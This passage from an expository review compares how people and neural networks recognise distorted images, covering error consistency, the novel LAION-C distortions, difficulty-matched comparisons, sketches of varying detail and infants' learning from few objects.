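| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| Vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| SWSL, a convolutional network | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.24 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |

For comparison, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, give a κ of about 0.39 between two people on this benchmark. Noisy Student was the most accurate network, but ResNet-50's errors were more like people's.

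The average combines two different patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), people were still more accurate than the networks, and more accurate networks made more humanlike errors. On the other twelve, where networks could outperform people, more accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors.

Training pictures seem to influence errors more than architecture does. On stylised pictures, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.56. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on stylised pictures, had a κ of 0.09. Part of that difference may come from unequal accuracy, since the second copy was trained on pictures like those in the test. But the same pattern appeared on sketches, where the figures were 0.74 and 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that networks trained on the same pictures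 learn the same shortcuts.

What a network is trained to do also matters, along with the amount of data. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the architecture and training pictures fixed and varied only the task, from predicting labels to estimating how probable an image is, which requires information about the whole picture. Networks trained on a mixture of the two tasks had a higher κ with people than networks trained on either alone, but a lower one than large image generators that had learned from far more data.

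### Distortions designed to be new

By the 2020s, the usual tests of robustness had become unreliable for networks trained on web images. Their distortions had been new to networks trained on ImageNet, but the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures like those in a standard test of distortions. A network trained on LAION could do well on that test simply because it had already learned from such pictures.

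They therefore invented six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, coloured, nearly vertical strokes.
- Glitched slides parts of the picture sideways and shifts its colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
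- Geometric shapes covers much of the picture with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the new pictures were about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for the older test. The researchers also argue that the new pictures must be more novel because networks make more errors on them. This is weaker evidence, since a picture can be hard to classify without being novel. Photographic mosaics and glitch art exist online, so the distortions are probably rare in web collections rather than absent.

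Nineteen students took part. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table shows accuracy on four of the distortions and the average over all six.

| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 47.0% |
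| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 67.5% |
| EVA02-L | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 19.9% |

The two EVA networks are large vision transformers, and overall they beat the best person. On the first three distortions, EVA02-L and the best person scored about the same (63.3% and 64.0% on average). The networks gained their lead on the checkerboard and on the two distortions that cover the object.

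The "best person" is a composite of different people, because each student judged only two distortions, with 300 pictures of each. About six people judged each distortion, while the study included 58 vision models, and the best of 58 is likely to look better than the best of six. But this can't explain a lead of 20 percentage points over the average person.

The vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above the average person but below the best. Both date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

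Networks may score well on the covered pictures without recognising the object, since the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of it at full strength. A network that detects water between the stickers and answers "boat" will often be right, and the researchers think some networks used the background in this way. They also suggest that EVA benefited from its early training, in which it had to fill in hidden parts of pictures. If so, the test partly resembled EVA's training, even though the stickers themselves were new.

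Li and colleagues found that κ between networks and people was no higher than about 0.45, and concluded that the best networks beat people by using different strategies. To support that conclusion, they needed to compare this figure with κ between two people, which they could not measure because no two people saw the same pictures. In the 2021 study, κ between two people was usually below 0.45.

### Comparing distortions that are equally hard

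Nobody has a list of everything an adult has seen, so "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, make this point and propose ordering distortions by how hard people find them. They reused human answers from the 2021 study. They first converted each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and then calculated

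score = (average with the distortion − average without it) / standard deviation without it.

Suppose people recognise 95% of the original pictures and 70% of the blurred ones. The converted values are 2.94 and 0.85. If the standard deviation for the originals is 0.5, the score is (0.85 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −4.2. A level of noise with the same score counts as equally hard.

The scores fell into four groups. People did about as well in the easiest group as on the originals. The researchers set aside the hardest group, where people were only guessing, because strategy can't be inferred from those errors.

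Pooling pictures of different difficulty can greatly inflate κ. Suppose two observers always get 100 easy pictures right, and each has a 10% chance of getting any of 100 hard ones right, independently of the other. On the hard pictures, κ is zero. But if we pool all 200, the observers agree on 91% of them, the expected agreement is 50.5%, and κ is 0.82, only because both observers find the same pictures hard.

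When difficulty was held roughly constant, the ranking of networks changed. Convolutional networks' errors were more humanlike than those of vision transformers on moderately hard pictures, but less humanlike on very hard ones. CLIP and another vision-language model, BLIP, did well on both. No network came close to the level of agreement between people, although that level is a rough estimate because only four people judged each condition.

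This makes for a fairer comparison, but the score measures difficulty rather than novelty. A cartoon in a completely new style can be easier to make out than a familiar street at dusk, so the study can't show by itself whether an invariance carries over to new kinds of image.

### Sketches with more and less detail

A sketch omits colour, texture and most shading, and a quick one omits much of the outline too. For *Evaluating machine comprehension of sketch meaning at different levels of abstraction* (2023), Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues had 5,563 people draw things such as lions and banjos with a time limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. They collected more than 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of thing. Other people then named the objects in a sample of 8,192 sketches, and the researchers tested 12 networks on the same sample.

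People and networks both did better with more detailed sketches, but the networks depended on detail more. Each extra second of drawing time raised accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points for people and 0.9 for networks. The more accurate networks were generally better at predicting which sketches people would find hard. CLIP came closest to people, but the researchers describe the remaining gap as sizeable.

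The accuracies are not comparable, because people chose from 1,854 names and the networks from only 128. The researchers had also trained a small classifier on other sketches for each network, so the results show that a network's internal vectors contain information about what a sketch depicts, but not that a classifier trained on photographs could name the sketch without further training on sketches.

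In the 2021 study, the networks had no such help. Most of them made similar errors on sketches, whatever their design. The exceptions were CLIP and SWSL, which had learned from hundreds of millions of web pictures. Their errors matched people's nearly as closely as one person's errors matched another's.

### Abstraction or coverage

CLIP may succeed with sketches because its concept of a chair, for example, is general enough to include drawings, or simply because it was trained on captioned drawings of chairs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the line between familiar and unfamiliar images is blurry for networks trained on huge private collections. They thought CLIP had probably been trained on few of their stranger distortions but many grey and low-contrast pictures. Li and colleagues cite later evidence that the usual tests of sketches and other styles overlap with LAION.

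The range of images in the training data clearly makes a large difference. When Li and colleagues gave a vision transformer extra training on their own distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The distorted pictures already contained enough information, but the network couldn't use it until it had trained on similar ones. The same was true of the networks that failed on unfamiliar noise in 2018.

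But training on the kind of picture used in the test can't fully explain the transformer's accuracy. Before that extra training, it already scored 51.2% on vertical lines, compared with 18.8% for ResNet-50 and about 6% for guessing. Something it had learned from the web carried over to pictures that were at least very rare there. Perhaps hatched drawings and brushstrokes had prepared it. If so, the invariance did extend to a new case, but one fairly close to cases in its training data.

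The clearest way to separate the two explanations is to remove every sketch from a web collection, retrain the network and measure how far its accuracy on sketches falls. A small fall would favour abstraction, while a large one would mean that the network had needed sketches in training to learn to ignore the difference between sketches and photographs.

A network that learns to group drawn chairs with photographed ones has found something they share, and people learn from picture books too. It is therefore reasonable to count learning from examples as abstraction, which supports premise 2, that classifiers learn to ignore irrelevant variation. Premise 4 makes a further claim about kinds of image that the learner has not met, and success on familiar kinds can't support it.

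### What people have already seen

People's robustness might also come from exposure to similar distortions, since adults have seen things through fog, rain and dirty windows. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* replies that people also cope with eidolon distortions, which jumble a picture's local structure and which hardly anyone can have seen before. This reply is good but not conclusive, because rippling water and patterned glass jumble what we see in a somewhat similar way.

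Infants offer a better test because they have seen fewer things. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025) starts from evidence that children aged 6 to 12 months can already apply some common nouns to objects they have never seen. In an older diary study, one boy's experience of "duck" consisted mostly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser.

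To find out whether this was typical, the researchers analysed 87 mealtimes recorded by cameras on the heads of 14 infants. They counted the objects in eight categories, such as cups, spoons and chairs. On average, a single object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of a category, and the three most frequently seen objects for 78%. An infant may therefore learn "cup" largely from one cup, seen upright, upside down, half hidden and in the sink.

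The researchers then trained small networks on sets of pictures that were either spread evenly over several individuals or dominated by a few individuals seen in many views. One collection had 1,500 training pictures of animal faces, and another had 3,600 of computer-generated objects. In every comparison, the networks trained on the uneven sets did better with new individuals. The advantage was small, and the researchers stress that they have not yet shown that infants learn this way. The results do show that training on many views of a few examples can be at least as useful as training on fewer views of more examples.

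Whether children need less data than networks depends on what we count. A child awake for 12 hours a day and making three glances a second will have made roughly 190 million glances by the age of four. That is about 150 times the number of pictures in ImageNet and almost half the number CLIP learned from. But many of these glances are nearly identical, they cover far fewer different objects than the datasets do, and few come with a name, so children learn from few examples of each category and very few labels.

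The choice of test pictures can also favour people or machines. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise them. The last small step reduced people's success rate by 0.71 on average, but that of computer vision systems by only 0.14. The researchers took this as evidence that people use features the systems lack. According to *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), later researchers used a machine to choose the crops, and a network's success rate fell fairly sharply while people's hardly changed. The original difference may therefore have come partly from choosing the crops at the point where people fail.
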